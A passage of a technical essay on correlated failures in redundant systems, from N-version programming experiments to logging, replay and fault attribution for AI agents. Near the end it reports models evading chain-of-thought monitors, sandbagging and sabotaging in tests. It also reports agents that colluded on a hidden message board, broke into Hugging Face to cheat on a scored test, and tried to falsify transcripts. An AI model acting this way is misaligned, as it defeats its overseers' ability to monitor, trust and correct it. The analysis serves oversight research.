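or about 0.06 percent. Now suppose that a tenth of each replica's failures come from a cause that affects all four at once. That cause strikes on 0.1 percent of requests. The remaining failures, at 0.9 percent per replica, coincide on about another 0.05 percent, which makes 0.15 percent in total. If half of the failures are shared, the total is 0.51 percent.

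| Failures with a shared cause | Four replicas, two or more fail | Seven replicas, three or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 percent | 0.003 percent |
| One tenth | 0.15 percent | 0.10 percent |
| Half | 0.51 percent | 0.50 percent |

Going from four replicas to seven reduces the risk about seventeenfold when failures are independent. It reduces the risk by less than a third when a tenth of failures are shared, and by almost nothing when half are. With half shared, four replicas are only about twice as reliable as one.

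### Programs written by different people

The obvious remedy is to give the replicas different programs. In *N-version programming*, proposed in the 1970s, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a majority vote selects the output. Some designers used two versions only to detect errors. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnected itself when the outputs of its two programs differed too much, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when the outputs of their two programs differed. Neither system could detect an error that both programs made.

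In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove mistakes the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 yes-or-no results that each program produced for an input with those of a "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests.

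Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on this experiment and a recent repeat of it, gives 127 as the expected number of inputs with multiple failures if the programs had failed independently.

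Redundancy still helped. The average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, while Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two programs in an average group of three failed together on about 37. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, that number would have been about one.

Many of the shared mistakes were in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero degrees and forgot 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The programmers' different backgrounds did little to prevent shared failures. Programs from both universities failed together, and the one by the most experienced real-time programmer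 shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, and they recommended against relying on N-version programming where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. Their count of shared failures is a minimum, because their tests would have missed a mistake common to all 27 programs and the gold program, though they thought such a mistake very unlikely.

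Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They also claimed that their own experiments had produced different results. About five years after the first publication, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that those experiments had never tested for independence. They added that the critics' programs had failed more often than those in the Knight and Leveson experiment, where failure rates were available. By then, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended.

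The critics also counted something different, pointing out that few of their programs contained identical faults. But programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson found many such cases, in which the same input triggered mistakes in seemingly unrelated parts of the code.

In another dispute, a critic argued that a vote fails only when versions produce similar wrong results at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. They are right about masking, because users need an answer. But comparing outputs detects a fault whenever two versions give different wrong answers, and misses it only when the wrong answers match. The 1,255 joint failures include both matching and differing wrong answers, so they overstate what a comparison would have missed.

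### The same experiment with coding agents

Writing 27 programs used to be expensive, but AI coding agents have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. The models came from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the languages were Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-test screening.

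On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. That excess is smaller than in 1986, but voting also helped less. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. This is about a threefold improvement, compared with about nineteenfold for the students' programs. Of the groups, 11,844 never failed, but those whose programs shared a mistake gained little from voting.

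Changing the programming language made almost no difference. According to Shape of Code, two or more programs failed on the same input for 426 inputs in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust. Since there were only 429 such inputs overall, at least 416 of them caused two or more programs to fail in each of the three languages.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, which all the programmers shared, so working independently could not protect against them. Knight and Leveson had thought the specification was not at fault because an earlier project had removed its ambiguities. If Ron and colleagues are right, some of the programs counted as wrong were based on a different interpretation of an unclear sentence than the reference program was, and the number of failures depends on which interpretation the reference program used.

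### Holesky, February 2025

Ethereum is a live system that comes close to N-version programming. Each validator runs an *execution client*, which checks transactions, alongside a separate program that handles voting. Several teams write execution clients, so a bug in one need not affect the whole network. The effect of a bug depends on how much of the stake runs the faulty client. If less than a third does, the rest can outvote the error. Between a third and two thirds, neither side can finalise blocks. Above two thirds, the network can finalise the wrong result.

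On 24 February 2025, developers activated the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks. The upgrade required each client to know the address of the program that receives validators' deposits, and that address differs between networks. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five client teams had not set the right address for Holesky. Their clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block that Erigon and Reth rejected.

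According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some of the three clients used an address of all zeros and others used the address for Ethereum's main network. Both errors made the clients accept the same invalid block, much as different faults had made the students' programs fail together.

Validators with more than two thirds of the stake ran one of the three clients, and they voted for the invalid block. Sigma Prime, which develops the voting client Lighthouse, describes what followed in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*. Users reported errors, and developers found the cause within an hour and soon issued a correction. But a checkpoint built on the invalid block had already become justified, and voting clients that were catching up with the network followed the branch with the most votes without checking its transactions. Some nodes could not return to the valid branch until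 Sigma Prime added an option to ignore a named block. The network went without finality for a long period.

Casper's rules against contradictory votes did not catch the original error, because the validators that accepted the invalid block agreed with each other. The rules became an obstacle when those validators tried to correct themselves. Suppose a validator had voted for a link from checkpoint 11 to checkpoint 12 on the invalid branch. On the valid branch, the latest justified checkpoint was 10, so its next vote there might be a link from 10 to 13. That link spans the earlier one, which is an offence under Casper. An accountability rule that detects contradictory votes can't distinguish an attacker from a validator returning to the correct result. Validators normally run *slashing protection*, software that remembers their past votes and refuses to sign such a link. EthStaker's *Holesky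 invalid block* (2025) initially told validator operators to leave it on, because slashings were making the network more unstable. On 28 February it told them to remove it.

PeerReview would have reported faults on both sides. In a system with several implementations, Haeberlen and colleagues let each node audit others using its own program as the reference. Reth and Geth nodes would therefore have exposed each other, each holding a signed log from the other that failed replay on its own program. The disagreement would have been a useful warning, but only the published specification, which contained the right address, could settle which side was at fault.

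### Language models that make the same mistakes

Copies that use models from different companies may still fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and measured how often both had chosen the same wrong option.

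| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 percent | 33 percent |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Every pair in the HuggingFace collection agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 percent of the pairs in Helm. Two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time.

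These percentages are conditional on both models being wrong, so they don't directly give the share of failures with a common cause. A checker that compares two models' answers misses an error when both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of four-option questions wrong, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong on 4 percent of the questions. They give the same wrong answer on 1.3 percent of all questions if they pick wrong options at random, and on 2.4 percent at Helm's rate of agreement. If they instead always err on the same questions, the figure at Helm's rate is 12 percent.

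The questions probably cause part of the agreement. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and human test-takers would also choose them more often than chance. An error in the answer key would make models appear to share a mistake, because good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Here, too, the count of shared mistakes depends on the reference being right.

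Using models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5 more percentage points of agreement on errors. The most accurate models, which an operator would naturally choose for redundancy, therefore tend to be the least independent.

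Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If *c*ₒ is the agreement observed between two models and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, their measure is

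κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

κ is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent ones would, and 1 for models that always agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions agree on about 65 percent of them, including 64 percent where both are right and 1.3 percent where they happen to choose the same wrong option. If two such models actually agree on 85 percent, κ is 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

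Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges. Nine models graded 39 other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. The effect was weaker but remained after the researchers allowed for better models deserving higher marks. One judge gave a small model from its own family 71 percent and a larger model from another company 67 percent, although the larger model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the small one 41 percent.

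Kim and colleagues explain that a judge overrates models weaker than itself because it marks their mistakes as correct when it would have made the same ones. Such a judge is like a PeerReview witness with a faulty reference implementation, except that it shares only some of the errors. It is therefore most likely to miss the errors that the copies it audits also have in common.

Both 2025 studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, mostly on exam questions. The coding experiment tested models from 2025 and 2026, but only on one small program. None of the three measured how often a group of current models agrees on the same wrong action in a deployed system, so the shares of one tenth and one half in the earlier calculation are only illustrative. The studies do rule out assuming by default that different models fail independently.

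### A later judge

A shared error that passes every audit still leaves a signed record. Haeberlen and colleagues describe PeerReview as two separable parts, a tamper-evident record and a component that checks it, and suggest replacing the checker where another would work better. Auditors of Internet routing could compare the record directly with a formal specification, and a court could examine an electronic voting system's record if someone contested the election.

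The same separation lets auditors recheck past behavior after the program is corrected. Suppose someone discovers the bug in the account program a year after the overdraft. An auditor can replay the old logs on the corrected program and find every account that paid out too much, when each payment was made and which replicas signed it. Without the logs, the bank would know that the program had been wrong but not which accounts it had affected.

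The new replay doesn't show that the replicas were at fault, because they ran the program that the rules prescribed at the time. If a trusted authority supplied that program as a signed copy, the signature identifies who issued the faulty code. Investigators can then turn to the people who wrote and approved it.

The record must contain enough for the new judge to repeat the work. A consensus certificate shows which replicas accepted a result, but an investigator also needs the inputs to tell whether the result was right. On Holesky, the invalid block contained its transactions, so corrected clients could check it again and reject it. If all the replicas read a false exchange rate, the log records the rate and when they received it, but the investigator needs an outside source for the true rate.

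How long operators keep logs therefore matters more for shared errors than for individual ones. PeerReview recommends keeping them for several months, which may be too short because shared errors can take much longer to come to light. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests corresponded to about twenty years of operation, because each test represented an unusual event that a radar might see once every ten minutes. The mistake with cosines made more than one program fail together on only eight of those tests, or about once every two and a half years. An operator who discards logs after a few months would probably delete the evidence of one such failure long before the next one prompted anyone to look for it.

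## Checking the record of an AI component

Once someone had corrected the program behind the overdrawn accounts, an auditor could check the old logs against it and find every wrong payment. A component built on a *language model*, which writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, can leave the same kind of log, but there is no corrected program to check it against. An *agent* is software that lets the model choose actions, such as running a command, and feeds the results back to it. Tamper-evident logs work for agents much as they do for other nodes, but replay works only under extra conditions, and deciding which step was wrong takes judgement.

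Suppose a research group asks a system of three agents, a planner, a searcher and a cleaner, to free up space on a shared server. The planner tells the searcher to find large files that no program uses. The searcher looks through one of the group's two code folders and reports that nothing refers to survey.db. The cleaner deletes it. The file held the only copy of a year's measurements, and a program in the other folder needed it.

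### A log of what the agents did

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a log designed for incidents like this, and one of its examples is a coding agent that deletes a production database. For every action, the recorder stores what the model proposed, the results of any automatic rule checks, any human approval, the command that ran, and its effects. It also stores which sources the agent had read, which software versions it was running, and which other agent had requested the action.

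For survey.db, the log would contain the cleaner's command, the searcher's report that preceded it, and an empty field for a person's approval. Logging the proposed action separately from the executed one can also help. If the model had proposed deleting only survey.tmp, and a faulty script had expanded that to everything beginning with "survey", the log would show that the script, not the model, was at fault.

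The entries form a hash chain, as in PeerReview. The flight recorder condenses each batch of entries into a 32-byte digest and writes it to a public blockchain instead of giving authenticators to other nodes. Two companies in a dispute can check the log without having agreed beforehand on somebody to trust. Recording added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the digests for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, cost $2.30. In tests, the full system detected every attempt to edit, delete, reorder or fork the entries, with no false alarms.

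A hash chain should produce that result. Detecting actions that were never logged is harder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent finds a way to delete files without going through the recorder, the log will have no entry for the deletion. An intruder who controls the host computer can add false entries and rewrite any that the recorder has not yet published or copied elsewhere. With batches of 100, those could cover the last hundred or so actions before the break-in, which may be the ones an investigator most wants to see.

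A file server could make omissions harder by refusing any deletion that lacks a signed log entry from the agent and keeping the signature, much as PeerReview's nodes do with one another. If the agent's log later omitted the deletion, it would contradict the signature the server kept. This works only if the agent doesn't control the server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified audit-trail integrity as a gap, and that its cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

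Unlike PeerReview's logs, the flight recorder's logs can contain confidential data. The recorder encrypts each event's contents under a separate key, so the research group could show an auditor only the three entries about survey.db. But the blockchain holds only digests, so if the operator loses or withholds the contents, the auditor can establish that the recorder logged something but can't read what it was. The operator is then in the same position as a node that doesn't answer a challenge.

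### Written reasoning is another output

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. An investigator would naturally look there to learn why the cleaner deleted the file. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of their log because its form varies between models and versions, it can raise privacy and intellectual property problems, and model providers may forbid customers to record it.

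The model's recorded reasoning also has a more basic weakness as evidence. A signed copy proves only that the model wrote it, and a signature on a weather station's report likewise doesn't prove that there was a gale. The model could write "No program uses this file" above a deletion command whether or not that was why it issued the command.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) gave this concern some support by acknowledging that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could better control what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled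 for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra violated security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, and that the company found no sign of reasoning hidden in code inside ordinary text. OpenAI still monitors chains of thought but concludes that auditors need other techniques as well. Operators who are allowed to log the reasoning have good grounds to do so, because a passage that reveals a plan to conceal something is a valuable lead, though an innocent-looking passage is much weaker evidence that the model is concealing nothing.

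### Why the same prompt gives different answers

PeerReview can replay only deterministic programs, and language models seem to qualify. At each step the model scores every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

In practice, running a model again on the same input often doesn't reproduce its output. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

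The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in these models with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. The main cause of the variation is that a server handles many users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the software divides up the additions, and it changes with the number of other people using the server. Programmers often blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but He found that the calculations behind an answer don't depend on this.

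In this case, an auditor who treated any mismatch as proof of a fault would wrongly accuse an honest server in more than nine out of ten audits. The most common of the 80 answers occurred only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match at most about 8 percent of the time.

PeerReview usually logs whatever varies. Here, it would have to record the batch size throughout the run. For some models, the log would also need to include other customers' requests, because when a model routes each token to a few of many specialised parts, the route can depend on what else is in the batch.

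Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. For example, the software always splits a sum of 1,000 items into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of blocks to suit the processor. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. They had taken 55 seconds before He's improvement to one of the slowest parts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34 percent for its own version. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, part of the documentation of a widely used program for running models, now lists the feature as an option on certain chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

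With this feature, the research group could replay the cleaner's run almost as PeerReview would. The auditor gives the model the logged prompt and the logged results of earlier commands, instead of rerunning those commands, and checks whether the model produces the same deletion command. The auditor needs the same model, software version and type of chip, since a different chip or software version can still change the output.

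### Comparing an output with a trusted copy

Providers that sell access to the same model often use different chips and software, which makes exact replay fail even when everyone is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an output departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced, and tests whether rounding could explain the difference.

Their main method uses a common way of introducing chance. The software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the auditor share the *seed*, the starting value of the random number generator, the auditor can recreate the noise and work out which token the trusted copy would have picked. The departure at each token is

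δ = (ℓ[*t̂*] + *T* · *g*[*t̂*]) − (ℓ[*t**] + *T* · *g*[*t**])

where ℓ is the model's score, *g* the noise, *T* the temperature, *t̂* the trusted copy's choice and *t** the token that the provider delivered. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Suppose the trusted copy gives "Queens" a total of 7.31 and "New" a total of 7.30. A provider that delivers "New" has a δ of 0.01, which rounding easily explains. A token with a total of 4.11 would have a δ of 3.2, and that calls for another explanation.

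The auditor averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold set using runs on trusted machines. Checking takes less time than generating because the auditor can run the finished text through the model in one pass.

More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in the tests. Karvonen and colleagues then simulated a provider that saves money by storing each of the model's numbers in only 4 bits, which makes the model less precise. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished this provider from an honest one almost perfectly. Small deviations were harder to detect. When the researchers accepted two types of chip as honest for one model, the range of innocent differences widened, and a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became difficult to distinguish from those differences.

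Real services have had faults of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies that offered the open model Kimi K2, in which the tool calls from some companies were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts.

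A statistical alarm is weaker evidence than a failed replay in PeerReview, because an honest provider can exceed the threshold by chance or by using a chip that the auditor left out of the trusted runs. The command that deleted survey.db may be only twenty tokens long, so checking it alone would probably not reveal a slightly degraded model, though a token that the trusted copy would almost never choose could still stand out. The auditor also needs a copy of the model. Anyone can get a copy of an open model, but only the provider or somebody it trusts can check a proprietary one.

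Other methods have the provider send *fingerprints*, compressed samples of the model's internal calculations, along with its output. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected the 4-bit model from just two tokens. But fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, so a dishonest provider can write any text, run it through the genuine model and send genuine fingerprints. Somebody could insert the command to delete survey.db by hand and still pass the check. The shared seed makes this much harder, because the inserted words would also have to match what the model would generate with that seed.

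A cryptographic proof that the provider ran the model correctly would remove the need for thresholds, but producing one takes far too long. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates of about 23 days of preparation and 18 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model of modest size.

If the cleaner's run passes all these checks, the auditor has good evidence that the stated model, not a cheaper substitute, produced the command to delete survey.db when given the searcher's report, and that nobody altered the command on its way out. **Replay can show which model produced an output, but not whether the output was right.** The reference implementation here is the model that made the mistake, so any error it makes consistently will pass, as the shared bug did when all four replicas overdrew the account. Judging the deletion wrong requires a standard from outside the model, such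 as the group's instructions or the fact that a program needed the file.

### Which step was wrong

Even with such a standard, the group still has to find out where the run went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, tests whether language models can do this. It contains the logs of 184 failed runs by systems of several agents, 58 from a system that people designed by hand and 126 from systems that software assembled automatically. For each log, experts agreed on the agent responsible and on the *decisive error*, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed:

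*i** = min { *i* : correcting step *i* turns the failure into a success }

Failure attribution methods receive separate scores for naming the right agent and the exact step. In October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues compared published methods with their own, EMFA, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. None of the methods had access to the correct answer to the task.

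| Method | Right agent, hand-designed | Right step, hand-designed | Right agent, assembled | Right step, assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Model reads step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

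In the assembled systems, simply asking a model which step caused the failure was no more accurate than guessing. EMFA does better by first working out which steps used information from which others. It traces the final failure back along these links, separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and narrows the search to at most four candidate steps. A model then judges which of these steps, if repaired, would have prevented the failure.

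Methods have improved considerably since 2025, but the best one still fails to identify the faulty step in half of the shorter, assembled runs and in two thirds of the others. A programmer can tolerate that error rate because a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes, but it is far too high to justify a penalty. If the agents had belonged to different companies, EMFA would have assigned the fault to the wrong company in more than a quarter of cases. These scores may understate what current models can do, since Liao and colleagues obtained them with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. However, three newer open models scored lower with the same method.

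Part of the difficulty is that more than one component could have prevented the failure. In the survey.db case, the file would have been saved if the planner had told the searcher to check both folders, if the searcher had done so unprompted, or if the cleaner had asked a person first. The rule picks the planner because it acted first, although many people would blame the searcher. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that models look worse than they are because benchmarks accept only one. That is a fair defence of models as debugging aids, but it doesn't help with blame, because the choice between plausible causes then decides who is held liable.

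People also agree less about errors as runs get longer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents 486 failed runs with errors marked by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs that averaged 120.

The experts behind Who&When judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the system. A rerun might not have given a clear answer, since an agent that varies from run to run could save the file in seven attempts out of ten. *Who&When Pro* (2026) instead creates failures with a known cause by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and inserting an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the cases in which the inserted error turns success into failure. It contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, with 18 types of error. *DeFA* (2026)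 notes that some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer.

Inserted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make themselves. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can help predict the label without a real diagnosis. AFTraj, another new benchmark, mixes inserted and natural errors. On it, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall. The classifier did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have changed the ranking. The score on natural errors is the relevant one for an operator investigating a real incident.

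All these tests also start from a run already known to have failed, as *CatchBench* (2026) points out about Who&When Pro. Nobody would investigate the cleaner until the program in the other folder stopped working, and by then the logs might be gone.

Diagnosis depends heavily on how much the log contains. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) compared complete records of runs with partial ones that left out some of what the agents had received, and found that the complete records improved the accuracy of attribution by up to 76.5 percent. In the survey.db case, a log of only the agents' messages to each other would contain the searcher's claim that nothing used the file, with no sign that the claim was false. A log that also held the searcher's commands would show that it had opened only one of the two folders. An investigator could then establish that the searcher's report had no adequate basis,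 without relying on a model's opinion or the searcher's account of its reasoning. The people who wrote the rules for both agents would still have to decide whether the planner's vague instruction excuses the searcher.

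## Whether blame after the fact suits redundant AI components

The research group could have protected survey.db by asking several agents whether anything used the file and following the majority, or by letting one agent act and repairing its mistakes later. AI safety researchers have proposed both approaches for far more capable systems.

### Voting before the system acts

In 2016, Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems act as people intend, proposed a form of masking called reliability amplification. He wanted to combine many weak agents into a stronger one, but their errors accumulate. If each of ten agents independently has a 1 percent chance of acting badly, and one bad agent spoils the result, the combined agent fails almost 10 percent of the time.

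His method uses three agents from the same source, such as three runs of one model, to make a single decision. They discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of being malicious. In about 0.03 percent of cases, at least two of the three are malicious and the scheme can't help. In about 2.9 percent, exactly one is malicious. If the two good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the malicious proposal wins a third of the time, and the overall failure rate is still about 1 percent. If it wins only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3 percent. The benefit therefore depends on how well good agents recognise good actions.

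Voting works for replicas of a bank account because only one answer is right, but an agent's task may have many acceptable answers. In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1 percent. Longer tasks are harder still. Several agents may each have a sensible plan, but once the system takes the first step of one agent's plan, it depends on that agent for the rest unless the others understand the plan well enough to continue it. A malicious agent that is much more capable than the others can also steer them towards mistakes they can't foresee.

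The method also assumes that an agent rarely fails on any given input, because voting makes frequent failures more frequent. If each copy fails 90 percent of the time on some input, a majority of three fails 97 percent of the time.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, address this by varying the models. To survive *f* faulty models, they run 3*f* + 1 of them, preferably from different vendors and with different designs and training data. The models work in isolation from one another, and an action goes ahead only when a quorum agrees. A supervisor can restart or replace a model that the others keep outvoting. They describe this as an architecture and don't test it.

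One of deVadoss and Artzt's examples is a self-driving car with five modules. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, so the car follows the majority and drives on. The majority is right in this example, but if the four shared a blind spot, the vote would overrule the only correct warning. They acknowledge that models with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision, and they suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions. They also cite the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers ran identical software while a fifth ran a separately written program as a backup.

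Requiring unanimous approval greatly reduces harm from independent errors. If four models each independently approve a harmful action 1 percent of the time, all four approve it about once in 100 million cases. If the models share half of their errors, unanimity does little better than the earlier vote among four replicas, and the group is only about twice as safe as one model. The group also blocks more harmless actions than one model does. If each model wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, the group rejects about 4 percent.

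### Correcting errors later

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano describes conditions under which a developer can let errors happen. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. The developer collects and judges the decisions the system actually makes, and keeps retraining the model. When circumstances change, the model may perform badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses become serious. Situations in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or take resources out of human control are not low-stakes.

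In his formal version, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and the latency *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before training on an earlier one can take effect. Over *T* decisions, the goal is to lose no more than about ρ*k*√*T* compared with a well-behaved model. The worst possible loss is ρ*T*, so this limit is useful only if *k*√*T* is smaller than *T*, or *T* > *k*², ignoring constant factors. That means 10,000 decisions for a latency of 100, and 100 million for a latency of 10,000.

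Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple learning problems, and Christiano argues that neural networks should behave similarly. His argument assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, which no developer has. He also warns that a low-stakes world can still be dangerous, because things can go wrong in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

Accountability also relies on finding errors after they occur and correcting their source. For AI components, it works only if someone has kept an accurate record, the judge doesn't have the same fault, the harm can be undone, and the blame falls on something that can change. A break-in in July 2026 raised doubts about all four conditions.

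### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were copies of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. It had started tens of thousands of agents and tried to isolate each one from the others and from the Internet.

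METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored automatically so that they could cheat on it.

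OpenAI gives the sequence of events in a technical report published on the same day as METR's.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert goes off. Staff trace the activity to agents taking the test, and on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal server, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
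| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI made the link a week after the break-in ended. By then, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

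### Records within the suspects' reach

An agent that can break into a company may also be able to rewrite the evidence. Some of these agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would search them for signs of cheating. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of some 1,300 transcripts, but the entries were all small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the authoritative record between 7 and 13 July.

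The agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the message board a day later. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the messages materially, but can't exclude it. The transcripts were also incomplete. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

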